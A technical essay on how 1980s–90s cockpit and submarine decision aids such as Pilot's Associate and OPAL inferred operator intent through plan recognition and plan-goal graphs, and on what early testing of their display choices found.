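# Inferring pilot intent in cockpit decision aids

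## What it means for a cockpit computer to infer a pilot's goal

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions and the situation, without asking them. Since the mid-1980s, engineers have built cockpit aids that try to infer a pilot's intent from control inputs, the state of the aircraft and the mission plan. The aids use the result to choose displays, catch errors or take over tasks. Artificial intelligence researchers call the general problem plan recognition, and they call a program that works on it a recogniser.

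Sensors can easily detect that a pilot has raised the landing gear lever, but the action has at least four possible explanations. Rouse and Hammer described them in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* (1990), while working on Pilot's Associate, a US military programme to build an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The pilot may be climbing away after take-off, or going around, which means abandoning a poor approach and climbing to try again. The wheels may have failed to lock down, so the pilot is cycling the gear by retracting it before lowering it again. Or the gear may be unusable, and the pilot is stowing it to land on the aircraft's belly. To help, the computer has to decide which explanation applies, because a pilot starting a mission needs very different help from one about to make a belly landing.

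Lowering the gear is no easier to interpret. A pilot might do it early because the hydraulic system is starting to fail and may not be able to lower it later, or delay it because a damaged aircraft could not climb away again with its wheels down. Doing nothing is ambiguous too. A pilot who leaves the gear down after take-off may have forgotten it, or may intend to land again at once because the hydraulics have failed. In the second case, a warning to retract the gear would be wrong, and Rouse and Hammer point out that the error to watch for is flying too fast with it down.

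### The problem and its terms

To infer a pilot's goal, a cockpit computer must find the goals and plans that best explain the pilot's observed actions, given the state of the aircraft and the world and a library of known plans. Methods disagree mostly about what makes an explanation the best one. The definition of the problem has barely changed since the 1980s. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) describes goal recognition as inferring an agent's unobserved goal from a sequence of observations, and gives the traditional method as abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

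An action here is anything the pilot does that the aircraft can register, such as moving a lever or speaking a command. A goal is a state of affairs the pilot wants to bring about or keep, such as being safely on the ground. A plan is one way of reaching a goal, so a normal landing and a gear-up landing are two plans for the same goal. Edwards, who was working on software for laying out workspaces, links the three in *Plans and Goals in a Testbed for Intelligent Aiding* (2000) using the psychologist Robert Abelson's rule that actions cause states and states enable actions. Lowering the gear causes the wheels to be down, and having the wheels down enables a normal touchdown. Having the wheels down is therefore both a goal and a step towards a larger one, which is why plan libraries tend to have several levels.

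A script is a stored procedure whose steps come in a largely fixed order, such as a checklist. *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy and Boys's late-1980s proposal from McDonnell Aircraft and Texas Instruments, uses "procedure" for nearly the same thing but allows some alternative orderings. Scripts are useful because the computer can draw inferences from the order of steps. If step four follows step two, the pilot has probably skipped step three. The computer can infer much less from a plan whose steps can come in almost any order.

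*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives the most careful early account of how to infer a plan from observations. Its example uses a library of four activities unrelated to aviation: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. If someone gets a gun, we can't deduce that they are hunting, because hunting implies getting a gun but getting a gun does not imply hunting. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every observed action must be a step in some listed activity. Under that assumption, the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

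Next the person goes to a bank. This still does not imply a robbery, since they might be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz adds a second assumption, that the best explanation involves the fewest separate activities, so the recogniser infers one robbery rather than a hunting trip and an errand. If robbery is ruled out, it infers the two innocent activities instead.

Both assumptions are doubtful in a cockpit. The first requires someone to list in advance every way of reaching every goal, and Kautz says the method suits stereotyped behaviour. Much of flying is stereotyped, but emergencies produce behaviour that isn't. The second is doubtful because pilots routinely do several unrelated things at once. McCoy and Boys address this. When an action does not fit the procedure the pilot seems to be following, their scheme allows for both the possibility that the earlier guess was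 wrong and the possibility that the pilot has started something else in parallel.

Kautz also concedes that a purely logical method cannot express that some plans are more likely than others before any evidence comes in. For example, far more people cash cheques than rob banks, and pilots retract the landing gear far more often after take-off than before a belly landing. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), a NASA memorandum, had already proposed weighing a pilot's competing goals by probability, using the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings.

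### Describing, prescribing and being watched

Working out what the pilot is doing is easily confused with working out what the pilot should do. Rouse and Hammer's example is the low-thrust landing, a faster approach for an aircraft short of engine power, in which the pilot lowers the gear late. A program that recognises this plan should check whether the pilot is using limited thrust, not whether the engines have faults. Engine faults are a reason to fly a low-thrust landing, so checks for them belong in a planner, a program that recommends what to do next. The pilot may be practising a low-thrust landing with two healthy engines, and the recogniser should still identify it as one.

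An aid that catches errors needs both kinds of knowledge, because an error is a difference between what someone is doing and what their goal requires. If the recogniser's rules are based on the assumption that pilots do the right thing, the aid will miss the error and give no warning. Kautz's theory has this limit by design, since it covers only people carrying out correct plans. McCoy and Boys make the looser assumption that behaviour has a purpose unless it is a mistake. That is more realistic, but the computer must then work out whether an action is purposeful or mistaken.

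Recognition also depends on whether the person is trying to be understood. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches someone who does not know or does not care that they are being watched. In intended recognition, the person chooses their actions so that the observer will understand what they intend, as a speaker does in conversation. Kautz credits the terms to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who studied dialogue. Their *Beyond question answering* (1982) argued that people expect a question-answering system to respond to goals they have not stated.

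Cockpit inference is mostly the keyhole kind. A pilot moves the throttle to change the thrust, without meaning to inform the computer. One exception is "fence check", a command McCoy and Boys mention that cues the computer to carry out a whole sequence of activities. The distinction can also become less clear as pilots get used to the aid. McCoy and Boys expect pilot and machine each to keep a model of the other, and a pilot who has learned which switch helps the aid infer the goal may start to press it for that purpose.

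Even a cooperative observer can misread someone's plan by assuming that the other person shares the observer's beliefs. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering* argues that plan inference often fails when the observer assumes that both parties hold identical beliefs about what actions do. A similar error can occur when a pilot and a computer have different information about the aircraft. Rouse and Hammer describe a pilot who gets no "gear locked" light but has flown past the control tower and has reason to think the wheels are down. A computer that relies on the light would classify the pilot's decision to land as a serious mistake.

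### Why designers did not simply ask

Asking the pilot would avoid most of these difficulties. The main argument against it in the 1980s was the pilot's workload. Fighters had filled up with electronics, and a single-seat fighter has no second crew member to share the work. In 1984 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* quoted the F-16 programme manager, General Ronald Yates, on the pilot: "Often, he doesn't know what to do first." Yates thought pilots already had enough sensors and switches and needed something to point out the most urgent threat. *Perspective on Intelligent Avionics* (1987) drew on interviews with operational pilots, who spent significant time managing electronic systems, often with only a rudimentary understanding of them.

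McCoy and Boys argued that computers would need to infer intent on a space station because there were too few operators, and in a fighter because there was too little time. The pilot had seconds to act and no spare time to train a computer to understand their needs. The pilot's hands were on a stick and throttle covered in switches, and the planned cockpit also took commands through a touch panel, a helmet-mounted sight and voice. Answering the computer's questions would occupy the same hands, eyes and voice that the pilot was using to fly and fight. The designers' solution was for the computer to use the commands the pilot was already giving, along with eye movements and direction of gaze.

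Their method runs a model of human performance backwards. Such a model normally starts with a situation, works out what it demands of the pilot, chooses a plan and then a procedure, and predicts the pilot's behaviour. The intent program starts with the behaviour, identifies the procedure, infers the purpose and demands behind it, and ends with the situation the pilot must believe they are in. It can then compare that situation with the sensor data. A match strengthens the inference, while a mismatch means the inference is wrong, the pilot has made a mistake, or the pilot has missed something important.

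This is a good argument for wanting inference, but it isn't evidence that inference works. McCoy and Boys offered no such evidence, because they had finished analysing the system but were still designing it. Their design combined inference from the pilot's behaviour with stated intent, which came as simple commands or as complex commands that the computer had to break down into steps.

A designer might also skip both asking and inferring, and rely on the mission plan that the pilot agreed before take-off, but missions change. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023), a proposal for helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft, starts from the problem that an assistant tied to a pre-defined plan can no longer help once events make that plan obsolete.

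### What the inference is for

The most modest use of an inferred goal is choosing what to display. McCoy and Boys imagine a pilot who opens the "Systems" menu after signs of engine trouble, and a computer that connects the two and brings up the detailed engine page. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for US Army helicopters and lists crew intent estimation alongside functions that select pages, remove unneeded symbols, place windows, and pan and zoom the map.

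The second use is error warning. Once the computer has identified the procedure the pilot is following, it can point out a skipped step. The third use is taking over tasks, such as performing the skipped step for the pilot. This is part of adaptive aiding, in which the machine automatically increases, reduces or redirects its help as the situation or workload changes. Finally, the computer can pass the inferred goal to other programs, so that a tactical planner does not plan an attack when the pilot is heading home.

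An associate system is an aid that combines such functions and takes some initiative while following the pilot's lead. McCoy and Boys grade its involvement on a scale from notifying to advising, assisting, and executing. Wrong inferences become more harmful along that scale, from the clutter of an unwanted map to an unwanted action that can become an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or cannot explain.

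Rule-based expert systems were one of two 1980s software developments that made this look feasible. They store specialist knowledge as if-then rules and apply whichever rules fit the current facts. One rule might be to infer a normal landing if the pilot lowers the gear below 2,000 feet while descending slowly enough. Rouse and Hammer use this rule to show how a plausible choice can go wrong, because altitude is misleading when the runway is on a plateau. Distance from the runway would work better. *The Pilot's Associate* describes the system of that name as a network of cooperating expert systems.

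A blackboard is a shared data store that several program modules read and write. One module might post "gear up", another might post "engine failing", and a third might combine the two into a guess about the pilot's plan. The other modules can then support or reject that guess. This design suits intent inference because evidence arrives in pieces from different sources.

### How an inference can fail

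The two basic failures are a miss, in which the computer fails to infer a goal the pilot has, and a false alarm, in which it infers a goal the pilot does not have. A single error often produces both, as when the computer mistakes a go-around for a belly landing.

The computer can also infer the right goal but the wrong plan. For example, it might recognize that the pilot wants to land but assume a normal landing when the pilot is flying a low-thrust one. It would then expect the wheels down earlier than the pilot intends, and might issue a warning about a deliberate delay. Some confusions between plans don't matter. Rouse and Hammer know of no way to tell an ordinary climb from a noise-abatement climb when the gear comes up, so they treat the two as one plan with a setting that can be filled in later.

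A computer sometimes infers a pilot's goal correctly but late. When a pilot lowers the gear for a second time, the action is part of a normal landing if the wheels lock and part of continued gear trouble if they don't, and nobody can know which during the few seconds the gear takes to extend. Similarly, in Edwards' layout software, a click on an object matched more than a dozen possible goals, including moving, rotating, resizing and deleting it, until the user's next action narrowed the list to one. A designer has time to wait for that next action, but a pilot with seconds to act may finish the task before the computer has enough evidence to help.

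The last failure is not noticing that the pilot has dropped a plan. The computer can infer this when the pilot starts an incompatible plan. In the scheme Rouse and Hammer describe, for example, a go-around cancels the landing it replaces. But pilots also abandon plans by not continuing them. Rouse and Hammer concluded that this case needed a separate mechanism, because if the computer drops a plan only when the pilot takes a new action, the old plan will keep determining what the displays show until then.

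## Pilot's Associate and the plan-goal graph, 1986–1989

Pilot's Associate, the programme behind the landing-gear example, was one of the two largest attempts to build an associate system. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded it and managed it jointly with an Air Force laboratory. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) describes the programme's history. In 1985 the programme awarded Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas parallel contracts of about $40 million each. Work began in February 1986, and by 1991 each team had demonstrated its system on a full simulated mission.

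DARPA wanted to advance software in which several expert systems cooperate in real time, and the Air Force wanted to find out whether such software could make fighters of the late 1990s more effective and more likely to survive. The designers chose the word "associate" in contrast to "drone", "assistant" and "coach". An associate could start tasks itself or even interrupt the pilot, but everything it did had to serve the pilot's goals, and where feasible the pilot had to authorise it, sometimes before take-off. An aid that works this way has to identify the pilot's current goals.

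In *Pilot's Associate*, Banks and Lizza (1991) divide the system into five parts. A situation assessment program tracked the outside world, and a system status program tracked the aircraft. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan briefed before take-off. The pilot-vehicle interface connected the pilot to the other four programs and contained the intent model.

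Other groups were building related systems. Demonstration One, a Boeing project under the same sponsors, produced prototypes of four avionics expert systems (Payne, 1988). The main one managed information in the crew station. At Georgia Tech, research on modelling operators led to OFMspert, an intent-inferring system for satellite controllers. *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) dates this line of research to the early 1980s.

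Pilot's Associate inferred intent mainly by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. Miller and Dorneich credit this approach to work by Norman Geddes in 1985. Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990), in *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, call the plan-goal graph the key to the system's architecture. The fullest account of how the method worked appears to be Prince (1989), *Submarine Operational Automation System Phase I Final Technical Report*, which covers six months of work at Lockheed on an aid for submarine commanders that the company derived from Pilot's Associate.

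### The graph

A plan-goal graph links actions to the plans they may serve, and plans to the goals they may achieve. Lockheed's engineers drew goals as ovals and plans as rectangles, in alternating levels. The top level holds the broadest purposes, such as performing the mission, and the bottom level holds individual commands.

A goal is achieved if any one of the plans beneath it succeeds (a logical OR), but a plan succeeds only if all of the goals beneath it are achieved (a logical AND). For example, the pilot could achieve the goal of having the wheels down and locked by lowering the gear hydraulically or by blowing it down with the emergency bottle of compressed air. A normal landing is a plan that requires both having the wheels locked and having the aircraft lined up with the runway.

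With this structure, if the computer knows only the pilot's goal, it still has to find out which plan the pilot has chosen. Once it knows the plan, it also knows which subgoals the pilot has yet to achieve and can prepare for them.

Each node in the graph is a template with blanks. A plan to attack a target has a blank for the target, so the computer can distinguish attacks on different targets. Filling in a blank is called binding a variable, and bindings restrict which nodes can connect. In Prince's example, a plan to go to waypoint X serves the goal of being at waypoint Y only if X and Y are the same place.

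Bindings cannot express every restriction, so a link can also have constraint functions, which test the bound values and the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. A constraint might compare the aircraft's distance from the runway with a limit, or check how many wheels have locked. If the test fails, the link does not apply, even though the graph contains it.

Rouse and Hammer call these action-to-plan and plan-to-goal connections interpretation links and describe two other kinds of link in the Pilot's Associate graph. An exclusion link joins plans that make no sense together, such as a normal landing and a low-thrust landing, so that only one can be active at a time. An information-need link joins a plan to the information the pilot needs to carry it out. For a normal landing, this could include a map of the airport and its radio and navigation frequencies. In the submarine version,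 the information for coming to periscope depth included the range and course of every nearby vessel.

The software stored each interpretation link as an if-then rule, with the parent in the "if" part and the children in the "then" part. A rule might state that if the pilot is making a normal landing, the pilot lowers the gear. Planning runs the rule forward, from the plan to the action, but to infer intent the computer has to run it backward, from the lowered gear to a possible landing. The backward step is not logically valid, for the same reason that getting a gun did not prove that the person in Kautz's example was hunting, so Prince calls it hypothetical reasoning. Without proof, the computer has to rely on the constraints and on the plans it already treats as active.

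### How OPAL explained an action

A program called OPAL (Operator Plan Analysis Logic) did the inference on the submarine. It kept lists of the goals, plans and scripts it attributed to the commander, and tried to connect each new command to something on those lists. Prince calls this "explaining" the action.

OPAL began with scripts, because matching an action to a known procedure is much simpler than searching a graph. A script consisted of segments, each containing one or more events. An event could be a command from the commander or a change in the submarine's state. The events within a segment could happen in any order, but all had to happen before the next segment opened. Only some segments allowed an event to repeat.

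For each active script, OPAL made three checks. It first checked whether the script's deadline had passed and, if so, marked the script as abandoned. It then looked for terminating events, which showed that the commander had deliberately stopped the procedure. Finally, it compared the action with the events in the currently open segment. If one matched, OPAL marked that event as done and treated the action as explained, since the commander was continuing a known procedure.

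When an action terminated a script, OPAL did not count the action as explained and kept looking for the commander's new purpose. This was sensible, because you can know that a commander has stopped one procedure without knowing what they have started instead. OPAL also ran the script checks when the commander had done nothing, because a change in the submarine's state could complete a step without a new command.

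If no script explained the action, OPAL searched the graph from the bottom up:

1. Treat the action as the current object, and check whether any plan or goal already on the active lists predicts it. OPAL runs the rules backward from the object to find a possible parent, then forward from the active lists to see whether one of the plans or goals there fits. If one does, the search has succeeded.
2. If nothing active predicts the object, run the rules backward to find a new parent whose bindings and constraints hold. Make that parent the current object and repeat step 1 one level higher.
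3. If no rule yields a parent, the path is a dead end. Back up one level and try another parent.
4. If the search backs up all the way to the original action without success, mark the action as unexplained.

When OPAL finds a path from the action through a new plan to a goal it had already attributed to the commander, it adds the plan to the active list. If the plan has a script, OPAL activates that too, so that the simpler script check can explain the commander's next steps. It also removes any plans and goals that conflict with the new plan. OPAL keeps these changes in a separate working copy until the search succeeds, so that exploring a possible explanation doesn't cancel plans the commander is following.

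When OPAL could not explain an action, it posted the action to the blackboard, the shared data store, for further analysis rather than treating it as an error. In the aircraft, a separate error monitor dealt with actions that made no sense. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, cite Geddes's intent model as an example of a model that supplies expectations. In their account, a departure from those expectations can lead the aid to monitor more closely and eventually to change how it helps.

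An important weakness of the method is that it does not collect and compare all the possible explanations. As Prince describes it, OPAL's search ends as soon as one path reaches an active plan or goal. If two plans satisfy their constraints and lead to active goals, the result would depend on which one the program tries first. Plans had cost attributes, meant to show which of several plans a person would prefer, but Prince does not describe the search as using them. Kautz's rule of preferring the fewest activities would at least have given a reason for choosing between the two plans.

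Scripts are probably more reliable than graph searches for inferring intent. Andes and Rouse, drawing on papers that Rouse wrote with Geddes and Curry in 1986 and 1987, offer the design principle that a model can infer an operator's intent more accurately when the task is more structured. A checklist leaves little room for choice, so an action that matches an open segment of the script is strong evidence of intent. Graph searches handle the parts of the job that give the operator more freedom, where the same action can have several good explanations.

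### How closely the aircraft version matched

There is good evidence that Pilot's Associate searched its graph in much the same way. Rouse and Hammer describe a rule-based search that starts from the pilot's action and moves up through plans and goals until it reaches one that is already active. In their account, as in Prince's, rules implement the links, and their conditions determine which explanation applies. New plans displace the ones they exclude.

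The same people also worked on both systems. Rouse and Hammer's company, Search Technology, had built knowledge bases for the pilot-vehicle interface and led the work on the submarine's command interface, which contained OPAL. Lockheed adapted the submarine's coordinating program from the Pilot's Associate mission manager. Prince says both programmes had validated the basic approach to plans and goals.

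Some of the borrowing is still visible in the submarine report. Lockheed kept a plan-goal dictionary that recorded each node's permitted parents, permitted children and exclusions. Prince prints a sample entry for a goal that the tactics planner (TP) satisfies, and its explanation reads "means pilot wants the TP as a resource". Somebody evidently copied the entry from the aircraft system, since a submarine has no pilot.

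The evidence is weaker for the other parts of OPAL. Rouse and Hammer explain the graph and the upward search, but they do not describe a script stage or a separate working copy for tentative changes. The aircraft version may have had both, since Prince calls OPAL a general-purpose system, but the similar graph search does not prove it. The submarine work also does not show that the inferences were accurate. In the first phase, Lockheed demonstrated the command interface on its own, with simulated inputs and outputs.

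McDonnell Douglas's team started instead from a model of human performance run backward, as McCoy and Boys had proposed. McCoy and Boys too favoured if-then rules for part of the model, because such rules can run in both directions. However, they suggested assigning a probability to the belief that a pilot is following a procedure and raising it with each matching action, whereas OPAL only recorded whether a plan was on the active list.

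### Raising the landing gear

In Rouse and Hammer's partial graph, the action of raising the landing gear is linked to the four plans already mentioned: climb, go-around, gear cycling and gear-up landing. The constraints determine when each plan is a reasonable explanation for the action. Rouse and Hammer spell out only the constraint for a gear-up landing. For most aircraft, that plan is a reasonable explanation if no more than one of the three wheels works properly even after several attempts. The conditions for the other plans follow from how Rouse and Hammer define them.

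A pilot might be on final approach with the wheels down and locked. The computer has inferred that a normal landing is under way and that the pilot's larger goal is to be safely on the ground. The pilot then adds power, begins to climb over the runway and raises the gear. A program working like OPAL would first check the landing script, which has no step for raising the gear. It would then check the graph and find that none of the four candidate plans is active, so it would have to test them as new parents.

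The program rejects gear cycling because the wheels have already locked, a gear-up landing because all three wheels work, and a climb after take-off because the aircraft has just been on approach. A go-around fits, so the program checks whether anything on the active list predicts one. The goal of being safely on the ground does, since a go-around leads to another attempt at landing. The program adds the go-around to the list and removes the normal landing, which the go-around excludes.

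If one wheel has not locked and the pilot raises the gear while continuing the approach, gear cycling passes its test. It serves the goal of having the wheels down and locked, which is part of the normal landing. The computer should therefore keep the landing plan active, even though it should drop that plan in the first case, where the pilot moves the same lever in the same direction. If repeated attempts leave only one working wheel, raising the gear can indicate a gear-up landing, and the computer must then drop the normal landing plan.

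The constraints do not always leave a single explanation. If a pilot whose wheel will not lock abandons the approach and retracts the gear during the climb, both gear cycling and a go-around could explain the actions. Rouse and Hammer note that pilots who had trouble locking the gear may leave it down during a go-around, so the gear lever is an unreliable clue in this situation. A search that accepts the first complete path would choose between the two explanations arbitrarily, unless the knowledge engineer, who writes the rules, added another constraint.

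The computer can't interpret the second lowering of the gear until the wheels have had time to lock. To fix this, Rouse and Hammer suggest deleting the link from lowering the gear to the gear-cycling plan. Lowering would then always count as part of some kind of landing, and the cycling plan would cover only the retraction. Although the computer interprets a plan by its links and not its name, they add that the plan should probably have been called "retract-and-retry", because "gear cycle" wrongly suggests that it includes both movements.

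A constraint can be wrong even when its data are accurate. To recognise Rouse and Hammer's low-thrust landing, the computer has to check the thrust in use, not engine faults. Checking for faults was an especially tempting mistake in Pilot's Associate, because the system status program already assessed engine health.

A rule based on engine health could miss a practice low-thrust landing flown with healthy engines. It could also infer a low-thrust landing that the pilot isn't flying, if an engine reports a fault but still gives enough thrust for a normal approach. The exclusion link would then remove the normal landing from the active list. Because a low-thrust landing calls for lowering the gear late, the computer would mistake a pilot who had forgotten the gear for one who was waiting on purpose.

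### Filling the graph

The graph can explain an action only in terms of plans that someone has put into it. Rouse and Hammer point out that their landing-gear graph could be extended with an arrested landing, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a wire across the runway. They also mention that in some areas pilots can land on highways, whose locations the computer may not have. If a pilot lowers the gear far from any known runway, the graph could give no explanation or the wrong one, even when the pilot's plan is good.

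The engineers collected the first knowledge for the pilot-vehicle interface on paper forms. They had already designed the structure of the graph, and the experts had to fit their answers into it. This did not come naturally to pilots, who tended to describe events and detailed examples rather than the goals and plans the graph needed. The engineers then had to rework much of the material before the software performed adequately, and they rarely asked the experts whether the changes were suitable. Rouse and Hammer later checked the resulting displays with one pilot over a 37-minute simulated mission.

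Some mistakes in a graph are easier to see in a drawing than in code. For example, when Rouse and Hammer draw only the exclusion links, it is clear that a normal landing, a low-thrust landing, a gear-up landing and a go-around all rule one another out. A program could check that every plan has its blanks defined, but it would need to know a lot about flying to work out which plans conflict.

During the six months of submarine work, the team broke the commander's job down into plans and goals three times, each time covering more of it in finer steps. A finer graph could distinguish more intentions, and the same search method worked on it. But the search was slower because the program had more rules to try, and an answer was useful for only a few seconds.

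### Accepting a proposal by acting on it

OPAL also had to explain plans proposed by the submarine's planning programs. It ran the same graph search on each proposal to determine how it fitted the commander's known goals. The graph included plans for accepting and rejecting proposals, so the commander could answer through a menu and OPAL would interpret the answer like any other action.

The commander could also respond to a proposal without using the menu. In Prince's example, the tactics planner proposes diving below the layer, a boundary in the water that bends sound and can hide a submarine from sonar. OPAL stores the proposal and records that the commander is considering it. The interface may show a message about the proposal and a graph of how the speed of sound changes with depth. If the commander then orders a depth below the layer, OPAL treats the proposal as accepted and notifies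 the planners.

An order that did not match the proposal could show that the commander had chosen another way of reaching the same goal. OPAL would then add that plan to the active list instead of the proposed one, so the commander did not have to stop and reject the proposal before doing something else.

This saved the operator work at the busiest moments. It also suited the aim Rouse and colleagues describe for the aircraft, which was to give expert recommendations in air combat without stopping to question the pilot. Rouse and Hammer confirm that plans in Pilot's Associate became active when the pilot accepted them or when the computer inferred them from the pilot's actions. They do not say whether an action alone could count as acceptance, so the submarine report is stronger evidence for that feature.

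An action can match a proposal by coincidence. A commander might order the proposed depth to avoid a collision rather than to hide from sonar. The order would satisfy the test, and the planners would treat the plan as approved even though the commander may not have read it. This error matters more when the computer can act on approved plans. In Lockheed's design, the interface could carry out some agreed actions itself, but only with permission given in advance.

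Andes and Rouse describe a general trade-off between telling the computer what you intend and letting it infer your intent. Telling it is clear but can take more effort than the help is worth. Letting it infer saves that effort but adds uncertainty. As the uncertainty grows, some tasks go undone because the operator and the computer each leave them to the other, and others get done twice. The aid then needs to check its inferences with the operator more often. Andes and Rouse conclude that if the inferences are uncertain enough, the best policy is to communicate everything explicitly.

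### Plans the pilot drops

Removing a plan from the active list was harder than adding one, because a pilot who gives up on a plan may do nothing to show it. OPAL ended a script when a terminating event occurred, marked it as abandoned when it missed a deadline, and removed any plans that conflicted with a new one.

These methods worked best for procedures with clear steps. Even for those, a deadline is a crude test, because an operator who is busy with something more urgent can look the same as one who has given up. A short limit would cancel procedures the operator still means to finish, and a long limit would keep abandoned ones active. Many plans had no script, and although OPAL recorded a start time and an expected duration for every plan, the steps Prince describes check only the deadlines of scripts.

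For plans without scripts, only exclusion remained, and it depends on the pilot starting something incompatible. Rouse and Hammer called for a separate mechanism, but adding it could mean changing the inference program's code, which they considered as difficult as adding a new function.

An abandoned plan also affects later inferences, because the search accepts any active plan that predicts the new action. Suppose a pilot decides against an attack without announcing it and, a minute later, turns towards the same area to rejoin another aircraft. If the attack is still on the active list, it may predict the turn, and the computer would then take the turn as evidence that the attack was continuing.

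## What inferred intent controlled in Pilot's Associate and what testing found, 1989–1992

Pilot's Associate used the list of active plans to choose what to show on the cockpit screens. The computer followed the graph's links from each active plan to its information needs and picked displays that met them. Rouse and Hammer call this plan-based display selection.

An information need might specify the range to a threatening aircraft and how precisely the pilot had to know it, which is more detail than the name of a screen gives. The knowledge base that Rouse and Hammer tested held more than 500 of these needs, each with five to ten parameters.

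A separate module chose displays in response to events, such as an engine stall, regardless of what the pilot was planning. It consisted of small programs, rarely longer than fifty lines, which engineers could correct fairly easily. Mistakes in plan-based selection were harder to find, because the computer might have inferred the wrong plan or linked the right plan to the wrong information.

McDonnell Douglas's version worked similarly. Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan, Air Force officers at the laboratory that helped manage the programme, describe it in *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), published by AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. A display manager scheduled displays by priority, using the active tasks' information needs, the mission context and an estimate of the pilot's workload. If a more important need already occupied the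 best screen, it looked for an alternative. It also accounted for displays the pilot had selected directly.

Both designs also included an error monitor. Lockheed's monitor used a graph of plans and goals to judge how serious a possible pilot error was. McDonnell Douglas had not built its monitor by the time of its October 1990 demonstration, but its system could already check whether active tasks were still appropriate given what the pilot was doing.

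### Acting for the pilot

The computer could also do some of the pilot's work. Andes and Rouse distinguish three forms of adaptive aiding. In allocation, the aid takes over a whole task. In partitioning, the pilot and the aid split a task; for example, the aid might designate a target while the pilot identifies it. In transformation, the pilot keeps the task but the aid makes it easier, for example by simplifying the flight display while the pilot deals with a failure.

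Through allocation, Pilot's Associate could turn on equipment, retune a radio or change the volume of sky that the radar searched. John Zenyuh, Ronald Small, John Hammer and Alan Greenberg write in Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995) that the programme also explored much wider powers, including authority to carry out almost any action or procedure on the pilot's behalf. McDonnell Douglas's software likewise performed actions "authorized for automation".

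Neither account includes a scale of authority levels for the pilot to choose from, but a British project of the same period, the Mission Management Aid, had one. In the same collection, J. Davies describes showing the aid to nine aircrew and asking how much authority it should have over each task. They could choose to have it act without telling the pilot, act and report, or wait for an instruction.

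The aircrew were content for the aid to do basic monitoring without telling them. Eight of the nine wanted it to wait for an instruction before changing the route. For most other tasks, they wanted it to act and report to them. They had watched a prepared scenario rather than flown with the aid, but their opinions suggest that a single authority setting for the whole cockpit would not have suited pilots.

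### A recorded mission and one pilot

The most detailed published test of how Pilot's Associate used inferred plans appears to be Rouse and Hammer's evaluation of its display choices. They used the programme's demonstration simulator, which represented a generic advanced fighter with three large colour touchscreens. In the mission, four of these fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase.

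A live mission on the system would have run several times slower than real time, so the engineers recorded the messages passing between its computers during an earlier run and replayed them to the display computers at the original mission times. The evaluating pilot watched the mission at normal speed but could not change anything in it.

The only subject was a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft. He already knew the mission, the displays and Pilot's Associate very well. Rouse and Hammer asked him to point out anything wrong with the displays, and asked about choices that looked questionable to them.

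They counted 22 problems in 37 minutes, or about one every 100 seconds. Several entries in their log repeat an earlier one, so there were fewer than 22 separate faults. They attributed two entries to training. The map had zoomed out to its maximum range because no threats were nearby, and they expected pilots to understand this with experience.

Some of the problems would have mattered in combat. At one point, the central display zoomed in to show an incoming missile that homes on radar emissions, and the pilot lost sight of his own attack and the missile he had fired. He had to keep his radar on to guide that missile until it could guide itself, then turn the radar off to defeat the incoming one. The software treated attack and defence as unrelated, but the pilot needed to see both to know when to turn the radar off.

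The system did better on the cases its designers had planned for. It correctly selected the displays for engines, fuel, weapons, sensors and electrical power. The pilot complained about some of these selections, but the person who had flown the recorded mission had made them. That person was not an expert pilot and had been calling up displays to show what the system could do. Rouse and Hammer found it hard to tell those choices from the computer's unless they watched the menus continuously.

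### Four kinds of fault

Rouse and Hammer divide faults in a model into four kinds, and the replay produced examples of each.

An incomplete model lacks a relationship it needs, and the remedy is to add it. For example, the software sometimes swapped two displays on the left-hand screen without accounting for the distraction, because its model did not include the fact that a large change at the edge of a pilot's vision demands attention.

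An inaccurate model has the right relationships but fits reality poorly, often because a number is wrong. The software treated the screen as slightly larger than its usable area, so a threat at the edge was only partly visible. This was the only wrong parameter Rouse and Hammer found, which surprised them because the knowledge base had thousands.

An incompatible model may be correct but use the wrong kind of quantity. For example, the software set the viewpoint for a perspective display using a preset camera position from each plan, but the pilot wanted to see particular aircraft and a certain length of the route ahead. Rouse and Hammer's remedy was for each plan to specify what had to be visible, using ranges, bearings and heights, so that the software could calculate a viewpoint that showed it.

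The system announced the tasks it had taken over, with messages such as "turned on X", even when the pilot had agreed before take-off that it should do them. It had no satisfactory way of deciding whether an action was worth mentioning. Andes and Rouse say that an aid must notify the operator when it allocates a task to itself, but the pilot found such notices unnecessary when he expected the action. He also wanted messages in the words a pilot would use. When the radio frequency changed, for example, he wanted to be told that he was now talking to the airborne radar aircraft, rather than be given the frequency number.

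Many of the other problems came from missing inputs and outputs. The knowledge base could not express a need to see the positions of the friendly aircraft the pilot was supposed to escort, or a need to see part of the future route. When missile sites appeared near that route, the display did not label their type until they transmitted or the pilot's aircraft came fairly close.

Rouse and Hammer traced these faults to two design habits. The first was building a function without asking when the system should use it. The engineers had treated taking over a task as a decision, but had not treated announcing the takeover as one. The second was basing decisions on too few inputs. Rouse and Hammer found many such decisions and none based on too many. They suggested counting the inputs behind each decision as a rough measure of how mature a knowledge base is.

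### Tracing a bad display to its cause

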